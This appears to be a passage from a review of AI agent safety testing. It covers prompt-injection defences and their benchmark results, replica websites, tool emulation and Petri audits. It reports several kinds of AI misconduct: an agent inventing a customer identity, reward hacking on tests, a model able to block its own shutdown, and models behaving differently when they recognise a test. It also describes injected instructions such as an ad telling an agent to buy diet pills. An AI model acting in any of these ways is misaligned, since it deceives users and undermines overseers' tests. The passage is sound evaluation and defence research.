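Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, describe a task for which a fixed plan is awkward. A user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. At checkout the shop emails a verification code, so the agent has to open the inbox, which also contains an advertisement with an instruction to buy diet pills. A system that labels everything the agent has read would treat the whole purchase as untrusted.

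Their system instead stores the inputs and outputs of every tool as database tables, and checks each new call against the records its arguments should come from. In this case, the product in the cart must match the shirt in the user's order history. The agent can read the advertisement and still buy the shirt, but the check stops it from buying the pills. The agent then receives the rule it broke, an explanation and the names of the tables it should use.

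On AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo, the system completed 61% of tasks with Qwen3 235B, and no attack succeeded. The completion rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than with no defence, presumably because the feedback also corrected ordinary mistakes. Stopping the agent at its first violation reduced completion by 36.2 points, and letting it continue with only the message "You have violated a security policy" reduced it by 10.5. Nine other defences were also tested. With six of them, including CaMeL, most attacks failed but the agent completed few tasks. The other three let it complete many tasks but didn't stop many of the attacks.

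The comparison may favour the new system, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its policies separately for each task, guided by examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. Buying the laptop is also harder than buying the shirt, because the user's order history shows which shirt is right but there is no trusted record for choosing a good used laptop.

| System | Benchmark and models | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
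|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | 0 (undefended: 152) | 50% (undefended: 84%) |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench; GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% (undefended: 12–67%) | 64–77% (undefended: 83–98%) |
| APPA | Bench-Corp; same models | 0% (not enforced: 30–38%) | 87–91% (not enforced: 88–93%) |
| CaMeLoT | AgentDojo; Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 53% (CaMeL: 51%) |
| Environment Steering | AgentDyn; Qwen3 235B | 0% | 61% (undefended: about 54%) |

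Figures on token use and delay are scarce. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that CaMeL's second model roughly doubles the number of model calls and that reading ten emails could add more than ten seconds. They base the delay estimate on GPT-4's speed. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that rejecting bad plans early saves tokens, but they don't measure the saving. Neither Kravchenko and colleagues nor Summers and colleagues report tokens or delays alongside their main results.

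### What the zeros mean

Some of these results follow from how the systems work, and others are observations about particular attacks:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The quarantined model can't call a tool | Construction, if the interpreter is correct |
| No call runs that the policy forbids | Construction, if every effect passes through the check and the labels are right |
| The labels and policies cover the harm an attacker wants to do | Measured on the benchmark's attacks |
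| The agent still completes its task | Measured on the benchmark's tasks |

The first two claims hold even against unforeseen attacks, but they depend on the labels. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to set up a test, but it fits the labels to known attacks. On the open web, nobody has a list of the places where attackers will hide text.

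The zeros also depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies enabled. Costa and colleagues examined such cases and discounted them. In some, the policy had blocked the call, but the benchmark still counted the attack as successful. In others, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only the text of an answer. An altered answer is harmless in some tasks, but when someone is using the agent to choose a laptop, changing the answer may be all the attacker needs to do.

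FIDES also has a proof about secrecy, which treats the language model as a deterministic function. The proof covers secret data that a tool call sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from which calls the agent makes. Tallam and Miller describe the same weakness in CaMeL. If a plan contacts a server once for each unit of a secret number, the server's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

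Some of AgentDyn's attacks are in the same document as information the agent needs, so no rule about sources can separate them. For these, *Environment Steering* uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions addressed to the agent. The software always runs this check, but the model's answer can be wrong, so the 0% attack success on AgentDyn partly measures how well the model recognised one style of attack. Across the paper's four benchmarks, with up to five models on each, average attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

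Old attacks are also becoming useless as tests. Kravchenko and colleagues found that an undefended GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of AgentDojo's injected instructions in 160 runs, while GPT-4o had followed 31%. A defence tested with Luna on those attacks would show zero attack success even if it did nothing. They therefore excluded AgentDojo and ran half of their tests with a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data. On AgentThreatBench, this raised attack success against an undefended agent from 12–14% to 40–67%. This is a good way to test an interface because the result no longer depends on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

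No attacks succeeded in APPA's 1,320 runs, but the runs are not independent samples of future attacks. They repeat only 44 task designs, and an attacker who finds an attack that works will keep using it. The true success rate could therefore be higher than about 0.23%, the upper bound that independent samples would give with 95% confidence.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a much-cited study, appears to show that blocking unsafe actions hardly helps. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on a single benchmark, τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A verifier examined each proposed action and could send it back for revision. The verifier caught up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both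 correctly and without a violation. With the extra checking and planning, the system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

Without the verifier, the agents still completed only 0–2.6% of tasks safely, so the verifier didn't cause the low rate of safe completion. They completed between 5% and 29% of tasks, safely or not. Almost every task GPT-OSS-20B completed involved a violation, usually an invented customer identity. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this, and the agent received full marks for the task.

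This verifier was also much weaker than the interfaces described above. It was the same language model with a different prompt, and after three rejections in one turn the agent's last proposal went through, though this happened in under 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. It was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer, and the invented identities entered through those tools. This may explain why it caught 94% of forbidden actions by GPT-OSS-20B in the shop while an audit found made-up data in about 94% of that model's runs there. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that rejects any identifier absent from earlier tool results, much as *Environment Steering* checks where a product number came from.

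No independent group has replicated the study, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty. The study does show that a small model may be unable to find a safe alternative after a refusal, even when the verifier gives a reason. Depending on the model and the domain, agents completed about 6% to 26% of tasks after an intervention. The experiments with APPA and *Environment Steering* used larger models and more specific feedback, and their agents recovered much more often.

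Newer models also do better on a comparable measure, though still not well. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces SafeActBench, which in most cases requires an agent to establish every necessary fact before it takes a consequential action. GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 got 61–66% of all cases exactly right. They were right 92–97% of the time in the group of cases that scored only the final decision, but 47–73% of the time in the groups that also scored the investigation and the actions. Deciding correctly is evidently easier for these models than carrying out the whole procedure, so a test of decisions alone would make them look much more capable than they are.

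### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Every system here depends on someone to write its policies well. In CaMeL each tool has its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend shared rules in a dedicated policy language. They did not measure the problem, but the experiments give their concern some support. The policies in *Environment Steering* were too strict for the model Kimi K2.5 and reduced its task success, which had been nearly complete on AgentDojo without a defence.

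Language models can help write the rules. Nikolaou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 derive rules from each user's request, and ordinary software translated its output into logic. The rules named exactly the right set of state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The set was wrong for the other 12, so someone still has to read the rules. If a rule leaves out a required action, the agent may stop early, and if it permits an unnecessary action, an attacker can try to exploit it.

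When a policy is too strict, the usual remedy is to ask the user for approval. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can exploit this. Each APPA approval covers a single call with fixed arguments, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different payment, but the user may still approve without reading. APPA also allows another language model to give the approval, which guarantees only that the second model agreed. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work, and Tallam and Miller infer it from research on other security prompts, so nobody has yet measured how much protection the user's approval adds to these systems.

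Tallam and Miller would reduce the number of requests by sorting actions into three tiers. Reading public or internal data needs no approval, changes to the user's own files need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and payments and messages to outsiders need full checks and a stronger form of approval. This suits an office assistant better than a buying agent. An agent that bargains with five sellers over four rounds sends 20 messages, all in the strictest tier, so the user has to approve 20 requests before the agent can pay. A policy could instead let the agent message any listed seller without approval, as long as the message contains only a price of up to $600. The user would then only have to approve the payment, but the agent couldn't ask any seller about the battery.

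## Tests on self-hosted copies of websites

A pay tool can keep the purchasing agent within $600, but it can't make the agent choose a good laptop or notice a delivery charge. Developers have to measure how often the agent gets such things right, and testing it in real shops means placing real orders. Many therefore use replicas, which are copies of websites that run on their own computers.

### Building, resetting and scoring a replica

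*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that many later replicas follow. It includes a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and an administration panel for an online shop, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software and contain data sampled from their real counterparts. Each site sits in a container, a package that holds a program with its files and database, and a script resets every container to the same starting state.

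WebArena has 812 tasks, written from 241 templates. In some tasks, the agent must answer a question, such as when the user last bought shampoo, and a program compares its answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the agent's answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning according to a language model. In other tasks, the agent must change something on a site, and a program inspects the site's database or the resulting page. For example, one task is to ask in a forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program checks only that the latest post is in the right forum and contains the words "a car in NYC", so a post that also gave the user's home address would pass.

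In 2023 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of them. Agents have improved a great deal since then. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 new tasks on 20 applications built to resemble services such as Slack and Airbnb. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each working through its developer's coding agent, both completed 62.3%. On tasks that involved two or more applications, their rates fell to 55% and 52% respectively.

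Scores are higher on the 153 sites of *WebHarbor* (2026). Coding agents built these replicas in about five months, and 57 volunteers guided and checked the work. The replicas include only the pages and data that the tasks need. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of the test tasks according to scripted checks, and 95% according to a language model that judged the runs. GPT-5.5 passed 27% of the tasks with a simple browser interface and 80% with a coding agent that had browser tools, so scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

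Scoring programs sometimes fail successful runs and pass failed ones. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failed runs on a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, under four settings. In each setting, between 9 and 14 of the failures were actually successes, and correcting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. One task is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating but was marked as failing, because the reference answer is that the shop can't sort by rating.

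For safety, passing a run that went wrong is the more serious mistake. Gan and colleagues didn't review the runs that had passed, so their audit doesn't estimate how often this happens. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that checkers written separately for each task, as in WebArena, passed some runs in which the agent had made things up. A check of the recorded network traffic caught these errors.

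### What a replica fixes and what it removes

| | On a replica | On the live web |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The same products and prices in every run | Changes at any time |
| State | A script restores it | Orders and messages remain |
| Other users | At most a record of what they once wrote | They reply, and they buy the last laptop |
| Time | The data stop at a fixed date | Offers expire and shops close |
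| Bot detection | None | Many sites block automated visitors |
| Login | Often completed in advance | Passwords, codes and expired sessions |
| Layout | Usually one version | Redesigns, pop-ups and regional versions |
| Adversaries | Only attacks that researchers plant | People who study the agent and adapt |
| Consequences | None outside the test | Real payments, contracts and disclosures |

Even the fixed parts of a test can change or become unavailable. According to Kerboua and colleagues, WebArena doesn't reset its sites between tasks, so an agent's mistake in one task can change the next. WebArena-Pro starts a fresh container for every task. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluated an agent on 789 of the 812 tasks in a revised version of WebArena, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could no longer be downloaded.

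For a shopping agent, the most obvious difference between a copy and a live site is that the live site may block it. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited the sites of 555 merchants with software that openly identified itself as automated. The software couldn't read the home page of 18.9% of all the sites and 29% of the retail sites. This was a company's pilot study of merchants that two payment processors name as clients, so the figures may not hold for shops in general.

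The same study also checked whether an agent could work out the terms of a purchase at 330 online stores. The total the buyer would have to pay was clear at only 18, although the software gathered enough evidence to rank only 115 of the stores. If a replica shop always shows the total, testing on it can't show whether an agent buying a $590 laptop with an unstated delivery charge would stop or ask, as a careful agent would, or carelessly pay.

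Login seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least in its simplest form. *WebHarbor* reports that four small models' success rates on WebArena fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points when they had to type a username and password they had been given. A live shop may also send a code to the user's phone, which this test didn't include.

A model may also detect that a website is a copy, for instance because its address contains "localhost", and behave differently than it would on a site where its actions had real consequences.

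### What a clean record shows

Suppose that the purchasing agent makes 300 purchases on replicas and none goes wrong. If each purchase goes wrong independently with probability p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, more than 95% of such 300-run tests would have had at least one failure. The same formula gives a bound of 0.23% for APPA's 1,320 runs.

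A failure rate of 1% is high for an agent that spends money. Over 1,000 purchases, the probability of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

and the expected number of failures would be ten. For a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 purchases without a failure, the rate has to be about 0.005% or lower. To establish that with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 58,000 clean runs. WebHarbor has 3,518 tasks, and most of them only ask for information.

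The calculation assumes that the scoring program detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 1.25%. The clean runs give no bound on kinds of harm that the program doesn't check for, such as an unwanted subscription.

The runs must also be independent. WebArena's 812 tasks would give a bound of 0.4%, but if an agent tends to pass or fail all the tasks from one template together, the sample size is better taken as the 241 templates, which raises the bound to 1.2%. Repeating the same tasks reveals failures that happen by chance, but not failures on tasks outside the benchmark.

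Above all, the bound covers only tasks and sites drawn in the same way as those in the test. WebArena-Pro has 300 separately written tasks but only 20 applications. If an agent handles all 20 without a failure, the upper bound on the share of other sites where it would regularly fail is about 14%, because the sample size is 20 rather than 300. Even this bound assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the sites the agent will use, but the researchers modelled them on well-known services.

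Even rare situations can greatly raise the possible failure rate if the replicas don't include them. Suppose 5% of live purchases involve something that no replica contained. The test sets no upper limit on the failure rate for those purchases, so all of them could fail. If the agent fails on 1% of the remaining purchases, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

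### Comparisons with live sites

Whether a replica's results carry over to live sites is itself something researchers can measure, but few have. *WebHarbor* compares the success rates of four agents on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, with their success rates on replicas of the same sites:

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
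| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The agents rank in the same order in both columns, which supports using replicas to choose between agents. But the gap between replica and live scores varies too much to predict an agent's live score by subtracting a fixed amount from its replica score. GPT-5.1 is less than two points behind Qwen3-VL-235B on the replicas and more than ten behind on the live sites. *WebHarbor* attributes the higher replica scores to the absence of outdated tasks and blocked access. About 22% of WebVoyager's tasks had become outdated because the websites had changed.

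A lower success rate in these figures isn't necessarily a safety problem. The rate counts a harmless failure, such as getting stuck at a bot check, the same as a harmful one, such as buying the wrong laptop. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether harmful mistakes are more common on live sites.

*WebHarbor* also tested whether skills learned on replicas carry over to live websites. A small model practised on the replicas by trial and error, with all 15 WebVoyager sites held back. Its success rate rose from 60.2% to 81.2% on the live WebVoyager sites and from 47.0% to 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web. A model that started from the same point but practised on live websites reached 74.1% and 67.0%. Its results come from an earlier paper, so the websites may have changed between the two tests. This is still good evidence that practice on replicas teaches skills that work elsewhere. However, the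 evidence is mostly about finding information, which was all that 128 of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks valid for all three models required.

An agent can also score very differently on two live benchmarks. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent called Browser Use. Its developers reported a score of about 90% on WebVoyager, but human graders put it at 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites. The two scores differ by far more than any pair in the table because the tasks, sites and graders were different.

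In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) examined why such figures vary. They reviewed all of WebVoyager's tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, such as a hotel booking for January 2024. About 15% of the tasks hardly needed a web agent, since a model could answer them from memory or with a simple search. Developers had also handled outdated tasks differently. One had removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, and another had replaced a search for a five-star recipe with one for a recipe rated at least 4.5.

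Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised set of 535 tasks with dates that update automatically, a required website for each task, and rules for when a person may step in to solve a bot check. Two people reviewed each run and agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI's Operator, an agent from 2025, completed 68.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. It succeeded on 100% of tasks on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops a competing agent, and they also made the tasks harder, so the 18-point difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong. The variation between sites is more informative, since the 68.6% average would badly mislead a user who mainly wanted to book hotels.

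*WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the web, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. In one group of 100 tasks, the agent had to reach the right page and extract the right information from it. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the right page in 43% of these tasks, but did so and gave the right answer in only 21%. Newer models would probably do much better at both. The result still matters for testing purchasing agents, which can open the right offer and then misread the price.

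### Changing page designs

Tests on live websites seldom show why results vary, because the content, the layout and the level of access can all change at once. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) varies only the page design. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods, including a modern shop with pop-up advertisements. The underlying data and the 231 goals are the same across all six versions, which makes 1,386 tasks.

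People completed about 97% of the tasks in every design. Agents' success rates varied more, especially for agents that relied on images. The model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 2.6% of the tasks in the oldest design and 21.4% in the fourth when it used screenshots in which software had marked the buttons and links. When it read the pages' code instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8% across the designs.

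Training on a single design made this worse. The table shows the success rates of another small model, Qwen3-4B, on three of the designs:

| Training | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 5 (modern) | Version 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these sites | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

The model trained on the oldest design did slightly better than the untrained model on that design, but about half as well on the modern one. A developer who had tested only on the oldest design would have concluded that the training helped. Training on five designs improved results even on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen.

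This is the clearest evidence that a page's design alone can affect an agent's success. But Ishmam and Marino tested small open models and no live sites, so the size of the effect for a leading model on today's web is unknown. Their versions also imitate past designs, and future designs may differ in other ways.

Yuan and colleagues made replicas less tidy in WebForge by adding disturbances such as pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and slow loading. Language models plan a task, generate a website for it, add the disturbances, and then check in a browser that the task can be solved. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the check. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models tested, solved 75.9% of them. Shopping and similar transactions were among the hardest tasks, with an average success rate of 48.3% across all the models, because one wrong step in a long checkout can spoil the result.

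Yuan and colleagues argue that the disturbances bring their sites closer to the real web. That is plausible, since real sites have pop-ups and cookie notices, but they didn't run the same tasks on live sites or compare results with and without the disturbances. So they haven't measured whether WebForge results carry over to the live web, whereas *WebHarbor* partly measured this for its own results. The tests also include only disturbances that the designers thought of, so they can't show how an agent reacts to one that nobody expected.

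### Which safety claims each kind of test supports

Replicas are most justified where a mistake would do serious harm. *SafeArena* (2025) added illegal drugs to a replica of a shop and political groups to a replica of a forum, to test whether agents would carry out harmful requests. Nobody could responsibly run that test on a real forum. A replica also lets testers repeat a failure exactly, change one thing and try again.

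The tester can also read the replica's database, whereas in a live shop they see only what the seller chooses to display. A program can compare the database before and after a run and list every record the agent changed, including a subscription nobody asked for or a second order. WebArena's checks test only for the intended result, but a developer could add such a comparison.

A replica contains only the obstacles that its builders copied. In a pilot study of 26 WebHarbor replicas, reviewers found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow functions in 14, and sent such faults back for repair. But reviewers can't notice that a replica lacks something they never encountered on the original site. *WebHarbor* warns that strong results on its replicas don't guarantee safe behaviour on live websites.

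| Claim | Evidence from replicas | Evidence from live sites |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can make a certain mistake | Strong, unless a fault in the replica caused it | Strong, but often impossible to repeat |
| A new version makes fewer mistakes than the old one | Strong for the tested tasks | Weaker, because sites change between runs |
| The agent changes nothing except what the user asked for | Strong inside the replica, if testers compare the whole database | Weak, because testers can't see the seller's records |
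| The agent copes with bot checks and current page designs | Weak | Strong for the sites and dates of the test |
| Fewer than 1% of real purchases go wrong | Weak without a measured comparison | Strong only after hundreds of representative purchases |

The live studies mostly ask agents to find things and include few representative purchases. For example, Akkil and colleagues changed a task to "book" a hotel into one to "find" a hotel. A test shouldn't leave hotels with false bookings, but avoiding them means there is least evidence about the step at which the user can lose money. A developer could provide some of this evidence by having an agent make a few hundred real purchases that can be cancelled, in shops that allow automated buyers. The results would not apply to shops that block agents or refuse refunds.

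An enforced limit makes the remaining uncertainty less costly. Suppose a company wants 1,000 laptops and its agent can pay only through a tool that allows at most $600 for each. If 1% of the purchases go wrong, as on the replicas, the company loses at most $6,000 on average. If the rate on live sites is 6%, the average loss could reach $36,000.

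## Tests in which a language model plays the tools and the people

Someone has to build a replica before anyone can test an agent on it, but a language model can take the replica's place. The model receives a tool's description and the history of the test so far, and writes a reply that the tool might have given, without any shop, bank or courier software running behind it. This is called tool emulation, and the model is called the emulator. The same model or another one can also write what the user and the sellers say.

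According to *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a model can write realistic tool replies from the history of the interaction, the tools' specifications, the format of their replies and an example run, without access to the environment it imitates. A tester can therefore simulate a lost parcel or a withdrawn offer by describing it in a few sentences, without making a real payment. The results apply to real purchases only if the model behaves enough like the tools and people it replaces and the agent behaves as it would with the real ones. Researchers have begun to measure both, and have found large gaps between simulated and real interactions.

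### An emulated shop

Suppose the purchasing agent can view a listing and place an order, with no shop behind either tool. A test might go as follows:

| Agent's tool call | Emulator's reply | Stock in a real shop's database |
|---|---|---|
| View listing 17 | Used laptop, $430, 1 in stock | 1 |
| Order listing 17 | Order confirmed, $430 charged | 0 |
| View listing 17 | Used laptop, $430, 1 in stock | 0 |

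Each reply is plausible by itself, but the laptop the agent bought is back in stock. The agent might reasonably conclude that its order had failed, and order again. The test would then record a double purchase, although a working shop would have refused the second order.

An emulator can also hide an agent's mistake. If the agent accidentally orders a laptop twice, a real shop with ten in stock may charge for both. The emulator might reply that the order already exists, because a well-designed shop would do that.

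### How accurately models track changes

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, the model received all the stored data, the call and the tool's code. It had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. Liu and colleagues checked both predictions by running the code. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

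| Changes the call makes to the data | Reply exactly right | Data exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3–6 | 75% | 17.5% |
| 7–12 | 74% | 26% |

All seven models predicted the data correctly at least 99% of the time when nothing changed, but only 10–23% of the time when something did. Accuracy recovers slightly in the last row because some of the largest updates repeat one simple change many times.

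When a model got the data wrong, its reply was often still correct. Among calls that made three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of such cases. In the laptop test, for example, a model would correctly reply "order confirmed" but fail to reduce the stock. Neither the agent nor a person reading the transcript could notice the error until a later call exposed it.

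The experiment was difficult for the models in some ways. A single wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields, such as the exact time of an order, can't be predicted without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But Liu and colleagues made the task easier by giving them the complete current data before every call. An emulator normally has to reconstruct the data from the history, so its mistakes can build up. The experiment is good evidence that hidden errors are common, but it doesn't give an error rate for any particular test.

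One remedy is to write out the current data after each action. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model that predicts what a program will do by having it track values as they moved between variables. The model could follow the values for hundreds of steps if it received the correct commands and the full state appeared after each one. A tester could go further and let ordinary software store the stock and the payments, so that the emulator only writes the text around them. The laptop could then not reappear, but the tester would have to do part of the work of building a replica.

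The emulator's knowledge of the tool also affects how realistic the simulation is. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the office application Lark with 50 recorded uses of the real ones. Simulations based on observations of how the tools behave matched the wording of real replies about three times as well as simulations based on documentation alone. Documentation alone is therefore a poor basis for a test, although it takes the least work.

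Real tools also fail, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes checks of whether an emulator reproduces errors such as timeouts and denied permissions instead of reporting success. It also checks whether earlier changes persist. GPT-5.4 had the best average score on the paper's checks, 72.93. An emulator that always reports success would never produce a timeout just after a payment. That is one of the most useful cases to test with a purchasing agent, since an agent that can't tell whether it has paid may pay twice.

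Emulating a whole market is harder still. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested models on worlds with several participants, where a game engine supplied the right answers. The models were good at extending trends but weak at predicting the effect of an intervention. Emulating a negotiation depends on such predictions, because the emulator must predict how sellers would react if the agent rejected their first offer.

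### Petri

Petri is an open-source tool, released in October 2025, that uses emulation to look for misbehaviour. Anthropic, which developed it, argues that people can't test models thoroughly by hand because there are too many possible behaviours. An audit with Petri involves three models:

- The target is the model under test.
- The auditor receives a short "seed instruction" that describes what to investigate. It writes the target's system prompt, the user's messages and the tools' replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
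- The judge reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests.

A seed instruction for the purchasing agent might be: "Give the agent a $600 limit and a seller who adds a charge after payment. See whether the agent tells the user." The auditor would invent the seller, the shop and the user, and adapt them to what the agent did.

According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator.

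Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute values depend on how many seed instructions give the target an opportunity to misbehave, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If half the seeds offered the purchasing agent a bribe, it would probably accept more bribes in the audit than it would in a shop, because it would get more offers.

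### Making an audit more realistic

Models can often detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Version 2 of Petri, from January 2026, therefore added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target. If an action seems implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand, for example by adding background details and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

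On Claude models, the classifier and the new seeds together reduced the rate at which targets showed awareness of being in a test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the more realistic tests. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that a likely reason was that the targets had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. A purchasing agent that never finds a hidden bribe, for example, gets a clean score without showing how it would respond to one.

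The classifier can only reject what the auditor invents. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases that it could copy or adapt. They measured the effect with a realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge model picks a transcript from an audit as more realistic than one from real use. If the judge picks the audit in 8 of 25 pairs, the win rate is 32%. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart.

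The main scenarios tested for reward hacking, in which a model produces the measured sign of success without doing the task. The auditor asked the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fix a bug so that a set of software tests would pass, and told it not to change the tests. One test contained a requirement that no correct fix could meet, so the target had to report the problem, fail or cheat. Across 50 audits in each condition, the real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

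This might mean that Sonnet 4.5 cheats equally often whether or not it recognises a test. But an audit with a win rate of 32.8% still looks less real than genuine use most of the time, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. The result also covers only one model and one kind of cheating, and the comparison used only 25 real transcripts, all from the first author's own coding.

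According to its reasoning, the judge rejected fewer audits for being "too clean", but slightly more for having inconsistent tool results, probably because a larger codebase was harder for the auditor to keep track of. More realistic material thus demands more of the skill that Liu and colleagues found to be weak.

Some tests look artificial however good the details are. In another scenario, the target learned that a new model was about to replace it and could block its own shutdown. Even with the real material, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones. A purchasing test in which a seller offers the agent a bribe would look artificial too, even on a perfect copy of a shop.

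Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further by using the target's own judgement. At each step, the auditor drafts several possible actions. A second copy of the target criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The table shows the realism win rates, along with the change in the judge's score for "concerning" behaviour:

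| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, new method | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

For coding tasks, they also ran the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so that it received a genuine system prompt and tool definitions. Combining this with a version of the first method gave the highest win rates on those tasks, but the best result for GPT-5.5 was only 9%. When shown an audit from the table beside a real transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 picked out the audit more than 90% of the time, even with the new method, and the other two models did so about three-quarters of the time.

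### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

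A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure. Counting how often it mentions a test gives a lower limit, since it can recognise a test without saying so. Asking it to pick out the test gives something closer to an upper limit, since it may spot a test when asked but never consider the question while working.

The effect on a test result can be written as a simple formula. Suppose that a model treats its situation as a test with probability a during tests and b during real use. Let m be its rate of misbehaviour when it does so, and r its rate otherwise. Then:

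rate in tests = a·m + (1 − a)·r

rate in real use = b·m + (1 − b)·r

difference = (a − b)(m − r)

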